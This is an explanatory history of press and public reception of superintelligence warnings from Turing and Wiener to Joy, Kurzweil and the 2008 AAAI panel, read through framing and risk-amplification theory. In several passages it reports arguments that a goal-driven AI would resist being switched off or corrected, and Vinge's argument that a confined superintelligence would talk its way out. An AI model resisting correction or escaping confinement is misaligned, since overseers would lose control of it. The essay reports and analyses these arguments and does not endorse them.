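# How the press and the public have received scientists' warnings about superintelligent AI

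## The claim about superintelligence and how its reception can be studied

A superintelligence is a machine intelligence that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, from proving theorems to running a company. Since the 1950s, some scientists and technologists have warned that people may build one and fail to control it. Journalists and the public have sometimes treated these warnings as science fiction and sometimes as a matter for governments. Researchers on media, risk and expertise have concepts for describing such shifts, but most were developed to study other subjects, such as nuclear accidents, the contamination of sheep and election campaigns.

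### The claim and the words for it

The simplest form of the warning begins with the possibility that machines will surpass people, since no known law of nature would hold their ability at the human level. Designing artificial intelligence (AI) is an intellectual task, so a machine that did it better than people could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. A machine that pursues a goal also has a reason to resist correction, because if its makers switch it off or change the goal, the original goal goes unmet. This could go badly without anyone making the machine malicious, because a slightly wrong goal is enough once the machine is much more capable than its makers.

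People can accept one part of the claim about superintelligence and reject another. For example, someone may expect machines to overtake humans in everything, but slowly and with engineers fixing faults as they appear. Someone else may worry about machines that resist correction but dismiss the idea that machines could improve themselves.

Journalists often use four terms interchangeably, which tends to hide these differences. Superintelligence is a level of ability. An intelligence explosion is a process in which machines design better machines, so that their ability rises very fast. The technological singularity is a supposed point after which machine-driven change is too fast or too strange to predict, and some people who use the term look forward to it. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, whether from AI or from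 other causes such as asteroids and engineered pandemics. Superintelligence could arrive over decades without an explosion, and an explosion could in principle leave everybody better off. A critic who shows that self-improvement must be slow has therefore ruled out an explosion but not superintelligence. A newspaper that reports this as the end of "the AI doomsday theory" misinforms its readers, even if it quotes the critic correctly.

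### Framing, agenda-setting and amplification

Framing is the choice of what a news story treats as the problem, its cause and its remedy. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, also includes moral judgement. His example is American coverage of the cold war, in which reporters treated a foreign civil war as a problem, blamed it on communist rebels, condemned the rebels as atheistic aggressors and recommended American support for the other side.

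Frames can change decisions even when the facts stay the same. Entman describes an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. With this wording, 72 percent chose the certain option. When the psychologists described the same programmes by the number who would die, 22 percent chose it.

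Suppose a researcher says that an advanced AI system might resist being switched off. One editor presents this as a story about human survival, with regulation as the remedy. Another presents it as a story about a company exaggerating the power of its product, and the remedy is for readers to calm down. Both can quote the researcher accurately. What they leave out matters as much as what they include. In Entman's account, American news before the Gulf War offered a choice between war now and sanctions with war probably later, and hardly treated negotiation as news. Negotiation therefore won few supporters, and politicians felt no pressure to discuss it. A fringe idea can stay fringe in the same way. Entman also cautions that finding a frame in a text does not establish that readers adopted it, so a count of frightening headlines is poor evidence that readers are frightened.

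Agenda-setting is the influence of media coverage on which issues people, officials or researchers think important. In *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), McCombs and Shaw studied 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not yet settled on a candidate in the 1968 presidential election. They asked the voters what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying, and compared the answers with the content of nine newspapers, magazines and television news programmes that served the town. The emphasis on the main issues in major news items had a correlation of +.967 with the voters' emphasis, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

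That number is weaker evidence than it looks. The tables list only five main issues, and the comparison is between voters as a group and the press as a group, so it cannot show that any one person's priorities followed what that person read. McCombs and Shaw themselves said that the correlations did not prove the effect. They thought it unlikely that voters and editors were reacting to the same events, since few voters take part in a presidential campaign or ever see a candidate, and what they hear from friends also comes mostly from the news. Their argument applies quite well to superintelligence, which nobody has encountered, though people who use chatbots every day now have some experience of their own to compare with the news.

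A month of heavy coverage of AI might raise the issue's salience, meaning how much it matters to people compared with their other concerns, without changing anyone's mind about whether machines will take over. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) describe how researchers later extended this idea of salience from issues to their attributes, which brings it close to framing.

The third theory, social amplification of risk, is that media, institutions and experts can raise or lower public concern about a hazard independently of the harm it has done. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, wanted to explain why hazards that specialists rate as minor sometimes cause enormous alarm. Their main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in the United States. They thought the released radioactivity was unlikely to kill anyone, yet the accident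 devastated the company that ran the plant, brought stricter regulation and reduced the operation of reactors worldwide. Concern can also shrink, as with indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt, which did serious harm but aroused little interest.

In this theory, a message about a hazard passes through "stations": the scientist who announces it, the news media, campaign groups, friends and colleagues. Each station strengthens some parts of the message, weakens others and passes on the new version. A large volume of information can raise concern whether or not it is accurate, and so can drama and symbols such as the mushroom cloud. Public quarrels between experts tend to increase alarm about a hazard that people already fear, because they suggest that no one understands it.

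Two points in the 1988 paper fit the AI case surprisingly well. Kasperson and colleagues wrote that a message from a group of Nobel laureates may get past filters that would stop a press release from the nuclear industry, and that a prestigious source can make up for a trivial message, at least for a while. They also listed, among the events that alarm people most, the resignation of regulators or company officials "in conscience", because the public concludes that managers are hiding something.

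The theory has limits. Kasperson and colleagues called it a fledgling framework in 1988, when the empirical studies that would test it were only beginning. They also denied that there is a "true" risk underneath the socially "distorted" one. That seems hard to sustain for extinction, because whether machines escape human control depends on press coverage only insofar as the coverage changes what people do. Their examples also mostly begin with an event, such as a leak or an explosion. There has been no accident involving a superintelligence, and for most of this history the press and the public have been responding to somebody's statement, so the speaker's standing matters more than it would after a reactor fire.

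### Who counts as an expert

Source credibility is how much an audience believes a speaker based on the speaker's apparent knowledge and honesty. *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (Huschens, Briesch and colleagues, 2023) traces the research back to 1951, when Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss found that people judged the same content very differently depending on whether it came from a respected expert or an untrustworthy source. Over time, messages from the untrustworthy source gained credibility because people forgot where they had come from. Later researchers separated credibility into competence, the ability to make valid statements on the subject, and trustworthiness, the willingness to make them. An audience may trust a retired physicist's honesty but doubt their knowledge of machine learning, and may well judge the head of an AI company the opposite way.

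The sociologists Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, wanted to treat expertise as something real, which people have or lack regardless of their titles or how they appear to others. They distinguished contributory expertise, which is enough to add to a field, from interactional expertise, which is enough to discuss the field competently with the people who work in it. Sociologists who study physicists usually gain only interactional expertise. Certificates don't determine whether someone has either kind. After radioactive fallout from Chernobyl landed on the hills of Cumbria in England, the local sheep farmers had contributory expertise about grazing on contaminated land that in some respects exceeded that of the government's scientists, who were reluctant to listen to them.

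Collins and Evans also argue that scientists, however famous, have no more technical authority than other citizens outside their own specialism. They allow a partial exception for "referred expertise", which means that someone who has contributed to one science knows what contributing involves and can manage a project in a neighbouring one. But they think people overrate it, because scientists mostly know distant fields through simplified accounts that leave out the doubts. As a result, outsiders often become certain before the specialists do. One would then expect famous scientists from other fields to sound surer about AI than the people who build it. The scholar Vassilis Galanos uses the term "expanding expertise" for the use of prestige from one field to speak with authority in another.

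Superintelligence is hard to fit into this scheme, though, because nobody has built one and so, strictly speaking, nobody has contributory expertise in it. Engineers who train today's systems have contributed to AI, but part of the dispute is whether their knowledge extends to machines far more capable than the engineers themselves. Philosophers who have spent years on the problem of control may know the arguments better than the engineers do, but understand the machines less well. Anyone who sorts the speakers into experts and outsiders is therefore taking a position on whose knowledge counts, often without noticing.

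### Four questions for any warning

Most readers cannot check a technical argument about AI, but they can look for indirect evidence. *Experts*, by the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), lists five kinds that a layperson might use to choose between rival experts: the arguments each gives, the agreement of other experts, credentials and similar appraisals, interests and biases, and past record. *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*, by the Norwegian journalist Jon Kåre Time (2025), applies the list to newsrooms, where reporters often have to pass on claims they cannot verify.

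Warnings about superintelligence can be assessed by asking what the speaker knows, what the speaker gains, whether peers agree, and whether the coverage reports the argument or only the speaker's name. A speaker's past record is evidence of what they know, but it helps less than usual here because nobody can build up a record of correct predictions about human extinction.

Suppose a newspaper runs the headline "AI will end humanity by 2040, says prize-winning astronomer". The article covers a talk launching the astronomer's book, mentions the prize in its first sentence and adds that 200 scientists have signed an open letter the astronomer wrote.

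The prize is evidence of contributory expertise about stars. If the astronomer has spent five years among AI researchers and can follow their disputes, that would be interactional expertise in AI, which is worth mentioning in the article. Without it, the astronomer is speaking as an intelligent citizen. Philosophers call it "epistemic trespassing" when experts speak outside their competence without properly qualifying what they say. An astronomer who is open about the limits of an outsider's knowledge is not doing this.

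The astronomer stands to gain from selling a book, but owns no shares in an AI company and may lose the respect of colleagues. An interest does not make a speaker wrong, as Time points out, and people with no interest may know less. If the speaker is instead an engineer from an AI company, the story becomes an insider warning, one from someone who builds, or recently built, the systems in question. The answer to the first question is then much better. The second question, about gain, is harder to answer, because talk of an all-powerful product might scare customers away or might advertise it, and an engineer who resigns to speak gives up a salary but may gain an audience.

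The 200 signatures are weak evidence until readers know who signed. Two hundred astronomers would add hardly any support to a claim about AI, but 200 AI researchers would add a good deal if they had weighed the matter for themselves. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so their agreement adds no further evidence. Knowing who declined to sign would also help.

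Suppose the astronomer told the audience that machines smarter than people could end humanity, perhaps by 2040, if nobody finds a way to correct their goals. In writing the headline, the editor dropped the "if", changed "could" to "will" and kept the mention of the prize. Real headlines are similar. Roe and Perkins (2023), in *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'*, collected 671 British headlines on AI from January to May 2023 and classed 248 of them, or 37 percent, as warnings of "impending danger". One quoted an unnamed "boss" on "significant harm" without saying who or what would be harmed. A headline has little room for reasoning, though the article may supply it. If it does not, readers can judge the warning only by the speaker's reputation.

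How well a warning does on these four questions doesn't show whether it is true, and neither does the press it gets. British journalists took seriously Andrew Wakefield's claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism. The sociologist Harry Collins told Time that a little statistical knowledge would have shown them that a study of a handful of children could not support it. Kasperson and colleagues counted radon among the well-documented and significant hazards, but hardly anyone took an interest as it continued to seep into houses.

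## 1950 to 1992: the first warnings from computing pioneers

The first people to warn that machines might take control were exceptionally well qualified. Alan Turing had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer. Norbert Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. I. J. Good, a statistician, had broken codes with Turing during the Second World War. Newspapers were already calling computers "giant brains", mostly with delight.

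### Turing's two talks

In 1951 Turing told a Manchester discussion group, the '51 Society, that once machines began to think they would probably soon outstrip people, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits on each other. He said people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. On the BBC's Third Programme that May, he was more cautious. He said that even if people kept thinking machines subservient, perhaps by cutting the power at the right moments, they would feel humbled as a species. He called the danger remote but not astronomically remote, and said it would almost certainly come within a thousand years if it came at all.

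A thousand years was a distant prospect, and the Third Programme had a small, highbrow audience. Newspaper readers who had heard of Turing might have had the opposite impression of him. Martin (1995), in *ENIAC*, quotes a press report of November 1946 on the computer Turing was designing, in which he rejected the idea that it could fully replace the human brain. He told the reporter that the fashion for running down human reason "leads straight to Nazism".

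### Wiener's argument and Samuel's reply

Wiener sought a public audience for his warnings about the new machines. In a passage of his autobiography that IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017) reprints, he describes moving from "the greatest secrecy to a position of the greatest publicity". At first he warned mostly about unemployment. In 1949 he wrote an essay predicting an industrial revolution "of unmitigated cruelty", but it was never published, according to a New York Times article by John Markoff that the website BeyondTHC reposted. Ten years later, in a lecture to scientists in Chicago, he described a larger danger.

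Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the published version of that lecture, argued that learning machines escape the fully effective control of their makers. He rejected what he saw as the ordinary view, that a machine can only give out what somebody has put into it and so must always remain under human control. His evidence was a program that played checkers (draughts). A simple game-playing machine scores each possible move, using fixed weights for factors such as the number and mobility of the pieces, and plays the move with the highest score. A learning machine also stops now and then to review past games and work out which weights would have fitted best with winning. After 10 to 20 hours of this, the checkers machine could beat the man who had programmed it.

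He next argued that people may be able to understand anything a machine does, given enough time, but the machine may have finished by then. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even if the brakes work. An off switch is therefore not enough, because the operators also need to know when to use it.

Wiener also worried about the goals people give machines. He imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum production, that bankrupts its owner by making bottles nobody will buy. In his grimmer example, a machine decides when to launch missiles. Nobody can train it on real nuclear wars, so it must learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win by those rules while sacrificing the nation. Wiener wrote that people who cannot interrupt a machine "had better be quite sure" that the purpose they give it is the one they actually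 want.

Wiener's warning did not depend on superintelligence. He expected the human brain to stay ahead of the machine at some level for a long time. But he thought the problem would get worse as machines improved, because complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. As an example, he suggested that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their duller Roman masters.

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program, replied in the same journal that September. In the reply's central passage, quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that a machine has no will. Any apparent intentions, he argued, are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary" ones derived from them by the programmer's rules. Unless it malfunctions, a machine produces only what someone put into it, so it cannot do anything until someone has instructed it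 how to proceed. In his view, anyone who thinks otherwise must believe in magic, or else believe that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

Samuel's reply is a good answer to the fear that computers will become conscious and rebel, but a weaker one to Wiener, whose war-game machine has no will and pursues exactly the goal its programmers gave it. The danger Wiener describes begins with the machine's subsidiary intentions, which Samuel grants. Their underlying disagreement was over whether understanding a program's rules gives someone control over what it does. Samuel's checkers program doesn't settle that question, since he knew every rule in it and still lost to it.

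Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Two years later he gave Fortune magazine a fuller argument. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) reports that Samuel expected programs to modify their own rules, write programs for other machines and even design more powerful computers, which is most of what an intelligence explosion needs. But he insisted that people would have to show the machines how to do each of these things, and would stay ahead of them because teaching them would require understanding more.

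He allowed one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain, but said the chance of building a reasonable copy was about the same as the chance of every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck added an estimate that the parts would cost more than $1 quintillion. That figure holds only if every neuron connects to every other neuron. With the average of 100 connections per neuron that Burck gives elsewhere in the article, the parts would cost about $10 billion.

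Samuel never changed his mind about Wiener's warnings. In comments he drafted for an editor of Wiener's papers, Samuel (1981) wrote of an "almost paranoid obsession" with automation and called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified". He also admitted that recent progress in computer chips would have made Wiener worry much more.

### Good's last invention

Later writers built on the argument in Good's 1965 paper, and Burden and colleagues (2023) quote its main passage in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*. Good used "ultraintelligent machine" to mean what is now called a superintelligence, and he was the first to argue that one would set off an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

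Good's whole warning is in that proviso. He opened the paper by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine early, so a journalist who read it could easily have taken him for an enthusiast. He published it in a technical series that few journalists would have seen. That April, TIME magazine ran its second cover story on computers. *The Computer in Society* (2013), TIME's look back at its old covers, describes a piece about computers in everyday life, which by then were used for more than 700 tasks, including deciding how to make sausages.

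### "Giant brains" in the press

The press had settled on its picture of the computer in February 1946, when the US Army showed reporters ENIAC, a 30-ton electronic calculator in Philadelphia. Martin collected 43 newspaper articles and five journal articles from 1946 and 1947 and sorted the words in their headlines. Headline writers called the machine a brain, a robot, a wizard or a "mechanical Einstein", and one Philadelphia paper said it thought "Faster than Einstein". None of the headlines Martin reprints from those two years warns of danger. The Los Alamos Times called ENIAC a "mathematical Frankenstein", but meant that it was fast and made no mistakes.

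Computing pioneers tried to calm the public reaction. John Mauchly, one of ENIAC's inventors, told the Baltimore Sun that the machine did not replace original thought. The physicist Douglas Hartree objected to the phrase "electronic brain" in a letter to the London Times, which ran under a headline calling the term misleading. The phrase continued to appear in other British headlines.

Some journalists covered the darker possibilities. In January 1950, TIME's cover showed Harvard's Mark III computer as a one-eyed naval officer, with the line "Can man build a superman?", as the Computer History Museum's *Time Magazine cover with Harvard Mark III* records. The cover story, *The Thinking Machine*, introduced Wiener as a "stormy petrel" who looked more like a stormy puffin. It gave a fair account of his forecast that automatic factories would devalue the human brain, then added that many colleagues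 accused him of sensationalism. It attributed to unnamed "philosophical worriers" the idea that computers might grow superhumanly intelligent and develop wills of their own. Near the end, the writer asked whether machines would one day rule, and closed with a joke from some young Harvard engineers that when the machine works badly they blame it, and when it works well they call it a tool that clever humans built.

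So TIME's readers did get the warning, but as a bit of colour followed by a joke. In the Daily Mail, Barber (1954) treated fear as part of the marvel, calling one computer "frightening and almost diabolical" and its value to humanity limitless. Barber did not explain why such a machine might be hard to control.

### What Martin could show about the public

Martin's better-known study, *The Myth of the Awesome Thinking Machine* (1993), combined newspaper content analysis with opinion poll evidence, according to Natale and Ballatore's *Imagining the thinking machine* (2017). Martin concluded that in the 1950s and early 1960s a large part of the public saw computers as "intelligent brains, smarter than people, unlimited, fast, mysterious, and frightening", and that journalists had given people this idea while computer scientists tried to correct it. The belief weakened in the early 1970s, as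 people began to use computers at work, but some still held it two decades later.

Martin's 1995 follow-up cites four surveys, from 1963, 1971, 1981 and 1991, in which what Martin calls a significant number of people still held this view, but gives no percentages. These people agreed, for example, that there is no limit to what the machines can do, or that they are "strange and frightening". The ENIAC sample came from documents in a patent lawsuit, and Martin assumed that it was representative. The first survey came 17 years after the headlines, and plenty of science fiction appeared in between. The beliefs do match the headlines, but that is weak evidence that one caused the other.

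Natale and Ballatore dispute the other half of Martin's account, that scientists were sober. They closely read about 200 articles published in Scientific American and New Scientist between 1950 and 1975, many of them by researchers. The researchers also compared machines to brains and treated existing failures as problems that would soon be solved. Critics answered them from early on, so the public argument was never simply between journalists and experts.

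### Shakey and the forecasts that failed

The best-known case is a Life magazine article from November 1970. Its author, Brad Darrach, had visited the Stanford Research Institute to see Shakey, a wheeled robot that slowly found its way around a few rooms and pushed blocks about. Darrach called it the "first electronic person". He also quoted Marvin Minsky, who helped found the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years, that it would then educate itself to genius level in months, and that if people were lucky the machines might keep them as pets. The article presented Good's idea of an intelligence explosion to a mass readership and predicted when it would happen.

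Minsky said afterwards that Darrach had misquoted him, and his earlier statements give him some support. In 1964 Burck reported his prediction that computers would be smarter than people "in many ways" in thirty years, and American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* quotes him as saying in 1967 that he expected the problem of AI to be substantially solved "within a generation". Both forecasts are much longer than the three to eight years Darrach quoted. But Minsky had also told Fortune that a machine capable of reasonable conversation might take only five years if researchers worked hard, so he was not always careful with dates.

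Nobody disputes that the other forecasts were made. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and he still stood by it in 1964. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997. According to American Heritage, Simon also promised that by 1985 machines would be able to do any work a man can do. By 1982 Minsky was calling AI one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on.

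Natale and Ballatore describe the usual history, in which the field lost credibility and funding in the early 1970s because its results fell short of its promises. They accept this explanation for the funding but point out that the field had been controversial since its golden years. The failures plausibly discredited the warnings too, since someone who stops believing that thinking machines are close has little reason to worry about controlling them, but this is harder to establish. In 1971 a New York Times reporter, quoted by Martin, wrote that the computer had been less useful than some supporters supposed and nowhere near as harmful as its detractors claimed, but this was one reporter's view of computers in business.

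### Why the warnings had so little effect

Turing gave his warning in 1951 and Wiener in 1960, before the forecasts had failed, so those failures cannot explain why the two men made so little impression. Any explanation is partly guesswork, because nobody measured how many people the early warnings reached, and a later count of AI articles in the New York Times starts only in 1986.

The disagreement among experts is well documented. Wiener was knowledgeable, but Samuel knew the learning machine better because he had built it. Samuel also worked for a company that sold computers, while Wiener had only books to sell. A journalist who wanted reassurance could get it from a real authority, as Burck did. Kasperson and colleagues might have expected the dispute to raise public alarm, but there is little sign that it did.

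Unemployment also got much more attention than control. Burck wrote in 1964 that unemployment was what worried "the columnists and commentators". That year 34 prominent Americans, including the Nobel-winning chemist Linus Pauling, signed *The Triple Revolution*, a statement largely about automation and jobs. According to Modern Age, a conservative journal, more than 500 newspapers and magazines discussed it within a year. Journalists were willing to cover a warning about computers when it concerned their readers' wages. Creative Computing's *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976) reported that more than a third of people felt that computers dehumanise society to some extent, and about a quarter thought they took more jobs than they created. Australians in Morrison's *A survey of attitudes toward computers* (1983) worried about both, and about the control that computers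 could exercise over their lives. That last worry could have been about government records as easily as about the danger Wiener described.

Other explanations are conjecture. Coverage may have been hard to sustain because the warnings came with no remedy. *The Triple Revolution* called for a guaranteed income, which an editor could support or ridicule, but Turing asked for nothing, Good wanted the machine built, and Wiener ended his article by urging scientists to use their imagination. Experts had also spent years telling reporters that computers were not brains, so a warning about machines outwitting people may have sounded like the sort of exaggeration they had been correcting.

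Burck was more optimistic. He discussed two researchers who had warned in Science against handing decisions to computers, and wrote that the existence of such warnings was evidence that people were unlikely to overlook them. Twenty years later, Stanford University held a programme in New York for some 1,200 of its alumni. Chace (1984), a professor of English and self-described "rank amateur user of an IBM-PC", told them in *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise* that their anxieties about AI were baseless.

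## 1993 to 2013: the singularity as a fringe idea

In 1993, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge told a NASA symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Over the next two decades, many journalists and scientists treated what he called the Singularity as close to science fiction, partly because some of its promoters also promised immortality.

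### Vinge's symposium paper

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) built on Good's idea of an intelligence explosion with an argument about speed. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, but people can test ideas in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that a machine that ran such tests faster still would leave people as far behind as people have left other animals. Good had hoped that the first such machine would be docile, but Vinge thought it would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

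He also argued that nobody could keep such a machine locked up. Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology, had proposed confining superhuman machines and examining their results safely from outside. Vinge asked readers to imagine being shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. (At that ratio, one second for the masters is more than eleven days for the prisoner.) Sooner or later, he thought, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set the prisoner free. Vinge argued that building rules of conduct into the machine would not work either, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable, and competitors would build the freer version. He expected laws against such machines to fail for the same reason.

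Vinge was more careful about dates than Simon or Minsky had been. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying "within thirty years" for thirty years, so Vinge gave a specific range, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He also wrote that if single neurons did far more computing than most researchers believed, the computers of 1992 might be ten billion times too weak. In that case his prediction would fail, and progress in hardware would level off in the early 2000s without anything "waking up".

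Vinge expected the sceptics to "have good press" for a while yet, and thought this reasonable, since it was probably foolish to expect human-level intelligence before computers were as powerful as a brain. That winter the magazine Whole Earth Review printed a version of the paper, titled *Technological Singularity*. In an introductory note, the editor Stewart Brand presented Vinge through his novels, one of which had just won the Hugo Award, science fiction's top prize. The note was accurate, but it encouraged readers to treat a forecast of human extinction as a novelist's idea.

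### Bill Joy and the power of a name

Bill Joy had developed an early version of the Unix operating system, co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems and co-chaired a presidential commission on the future of information technology. In 1998, in a hotel bar, he met Ray Kurzweil, who had invented the first reading machine for the blind. Kurzweil told him that people would turn into robots or merge with them. Joy had always considered such ideas science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil, and the conversation frightened him.

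In *Why the future doesn't need us*, the cover article of Wired magazine's April issue, Joy (2000) grouped robots with genetic engineering and nanotechnology because all three could produce things that copy themselves. A bomb goes off only once, but a single robot, microbe or microscopic machine could become many. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and large facilities, while Joy thought the new technologies would require only knowledge, which put them within reach of small groups. He expected that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of the time, enough for an intelligent robot, and he saw only a small step from there to a robot species. He had spent his career struggling to make software reliable, so he doubted that people would design these technologies well.

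Unlike those who had issued earlier warnings, Joy proposed a remedy, which was to give up research that was too dangerous. He called this "relinquishment" and cited the American decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent.

Reporters were open about being interested in Bill Joy's warning because of his credentials. In *From Internet Scientist, a Preview of Extinction*, a Washington Post story, Garreau (2000) wrote that the prediction was striking because it came from a man who had invented much of the technology and not from a critic of it. The reporter John Markoff wrote in a March 2000 news story that such warnings were not new but had typically come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream. The Globe and Mail put the credential in its headline, *Technology close to being out of control, respected Silicon Valley figure writes* (2000). In *Bill Joy on the threats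 of technology*, posted to an internet mailing list, Cisler (2000) recommended the essay for its writer's credentials, since others had already said the same things.

Joy encouraged the comparison with great scientists by telling Garreau that he meant his warning to recall Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb. By July, Wired's letters page, *Rants & Raves* (2000), was quoting a London Times report that the essay "is being compared to" Einstein's letter, without mentioning that Joy had made the comparison himself before the issue went on sale.

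Joy knew a lot about software and networks, but he had never worked on intelligent machines and wrote that he had never felt he was designing one. He said openly that he was entering the debate "as a generalist". His company sold technology, so he had no obvious interest in frightening people about it, which probably explains why the coverage was so respectful. Markoff also reported the argument itself, including self-replication and relinquishment, so readers did not have to rely on Joy's reputation alone.

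Other prominent people shared some of Joy's concern, but their letters did not support a warning about superintelligence. Wired printed letters from two Nobel laureates, neither of whom mentioned robots. Harold Kroto shared Joy's "apprehension" and called for educating policymakers and the public. The physicist Mel Schwartz thought the problems were closer than most people imagined, but his examples were cloned animals and immortality. Rich Gold, a research manager at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), found robots less worrying than genetic engineering, which he wanted people to handle as cautiously as plutonium.

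Others were unimpressed by Joy's essay. Jennifer Pournelle, who edited publications at a University of California institute on global conflict, replied that nobody could yet write a bug-free word processor and that her health insurer needed four people to process one $50 claim. The computer scientist Michael Dertouzos objected that faster chips do not automatically become smarter (Foresight Institute, *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*). Nathan Myhrvold of Microsoft told Markoff that people had made apocalyptic predictions for as long as there had been technology. In *Joy, to the World*, the columnist Virginia Postrel called the essay "a techno-celebrity's childish manifesto" and credited its success to Wired's "hype machine". Wired's news site summed up Silicon Valley's reaction in the headline of Chaudhry's *Valley to Bill Joy: 'Zzzzzzz'* (2000).

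### The best reply to Joy

Brown and Duguid (2000) gave a more considered answer in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*. John Seely Brown was chief scientist of Xerox and ran PARC, and Paul Duguid studied technology and society at Berkeley. They thought Joy foresaw the technology but not the controls on it. In the 1950s, enthusiasts had promised a nuclear reactor in every home and pessimists had expected apocalypse. Neither happened, because protesters, regulators, treaties and worried neighbours greatly slowed the development of nuclear power. Genetic engineering had looked unstoppable a year before Joy's essay appeared, but then consumers boycotted modified food and the agricultural company Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds.

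They also accused futurists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", meaning that futurists assume every step after the first is trivial. Joy had gone from molecules that copy themselves to a robot species in a few pages. They wrote that robots could hardly learn at all, and that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the language or common sense of a five-year-old.

Brown and Duguid argued that a warning can help prevent what it predicts, because a society that has heard it can act on it. Thomas Malthus predicted that population growth would end in starvation, and H. G. Wells predicted that technology would crush society. Brown and Duguid believed both men had helped to prevent these outcomes. In their view, a forecaster who is proved wrong may therefore have done some good, and they thanked Joy for raising the alarm.

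The reply is strong against Joy's picture of technology advancing with nobody in control, but weaker on timing. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did much to slow nuclear power, and society survived both. If society did not survive its first serious accident with a superintelligence, it could not learn from it. Brown and Duguid could answer that such a machine was too remote to worry about, but that answer depended on their technical judgement, and their judgement about language has not held up.

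### Kurzweil, the Summits and the Rapture

Kurzweil drew a different conclusion from the same forecasts. His 2005 book was titled *The Singularity Is Near: When Humans Transcend Biology*, and Burden and colleagues report that he confidently dated the singularity to 2045. He also expected the twenty-first century to bring 20,000 years' worth of progress. He did admit to dangers, and in Joy's essay he gives humanity "a better than even chance" of coming through. Those odds are more alarming because he says people have always accused him of optimism. But the promise of near-immortality made a much better news story than the dangers did.

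The researcher Brigitte Nerlich searched a news database for articles on AI and existential risk. The first British headline in the results, from 2007, was "We will have the power of the gods…" (Nerlich, 2023, *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*). The story was about a television series in which the physicist Michio Kaku interviewed Kurzweil and others.

The Singularity Summits put people who were hopeful about the Singularity on the same stage as people who feared it. Orban (2009), in *Singularity Summit 2009*, an enthusiastic report for the website Singularity Hub, counted more than 800 people at that October's meeting in New York. The investor Peter Thiel spoke on economics and the Singularity, and Aubrey de Grey on the link between the Singularity and defeating ageing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build safe advanced AI, spoke on "cognitive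 biases and giant risks". A reporter covering Yudkowsky's talk would have had to explain why it was on the same programme as the others.

Commentators readily compared the singularity to religion. Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, wrote in his 2003 book *Our Final Century* that Vinge and Kurzweil were at or even beyond the edge of the "visionary fringe". He likened belief in the Singularity to some Christians' belief that God will lift the faithful to heaven in the Rapture. The scholars Geraci and Robinson later argued that technologists who promise immortal minds inside machines really are doing religious work, and complained of the "shrill tone" of popular media on the subject.

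The comparison is fair to people who hoped to escape death. It suggests they believed in the singularity because they wanted to, which is a reason to trust their judgement less. It does not apply to Joy, who hated the prospect, or Vinge, who wrote that he would sometimes be more comfortable watching the singularity from a thousand years away. When the comparison was applied to everyone who used the word "singularity", readers could dismiss the warnings along with the hopes.

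In June 2008, IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of the world's largest association of engineers, devoted an issue to the Singularity and gave sceptics a good deal of space. The science writer John Horgan argued that copying a mind into a computer was a distant prospect because neuroscientists had no idea how brain cells produce thought. The physicist Richard Jones argued that the tiny rigid machines on which Kurzweil's hopes partly depended would not work as planned, because everything jostles and sticks at that scale. Both objections are serious problems for the hope of living forever as software. They have much less force against Good's argument, which does not require a machine to be modelled closely on the brain or to use nanotechnology.

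### The AI researchers respond

In 2008, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a panel to examine how AI might affect society in the long run. He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. In its charge to the panel, AAAI cited media discussion and anxieties about AI among scientists and the public among its reasons for the study, and asked for a report on their "myths and potential realities".

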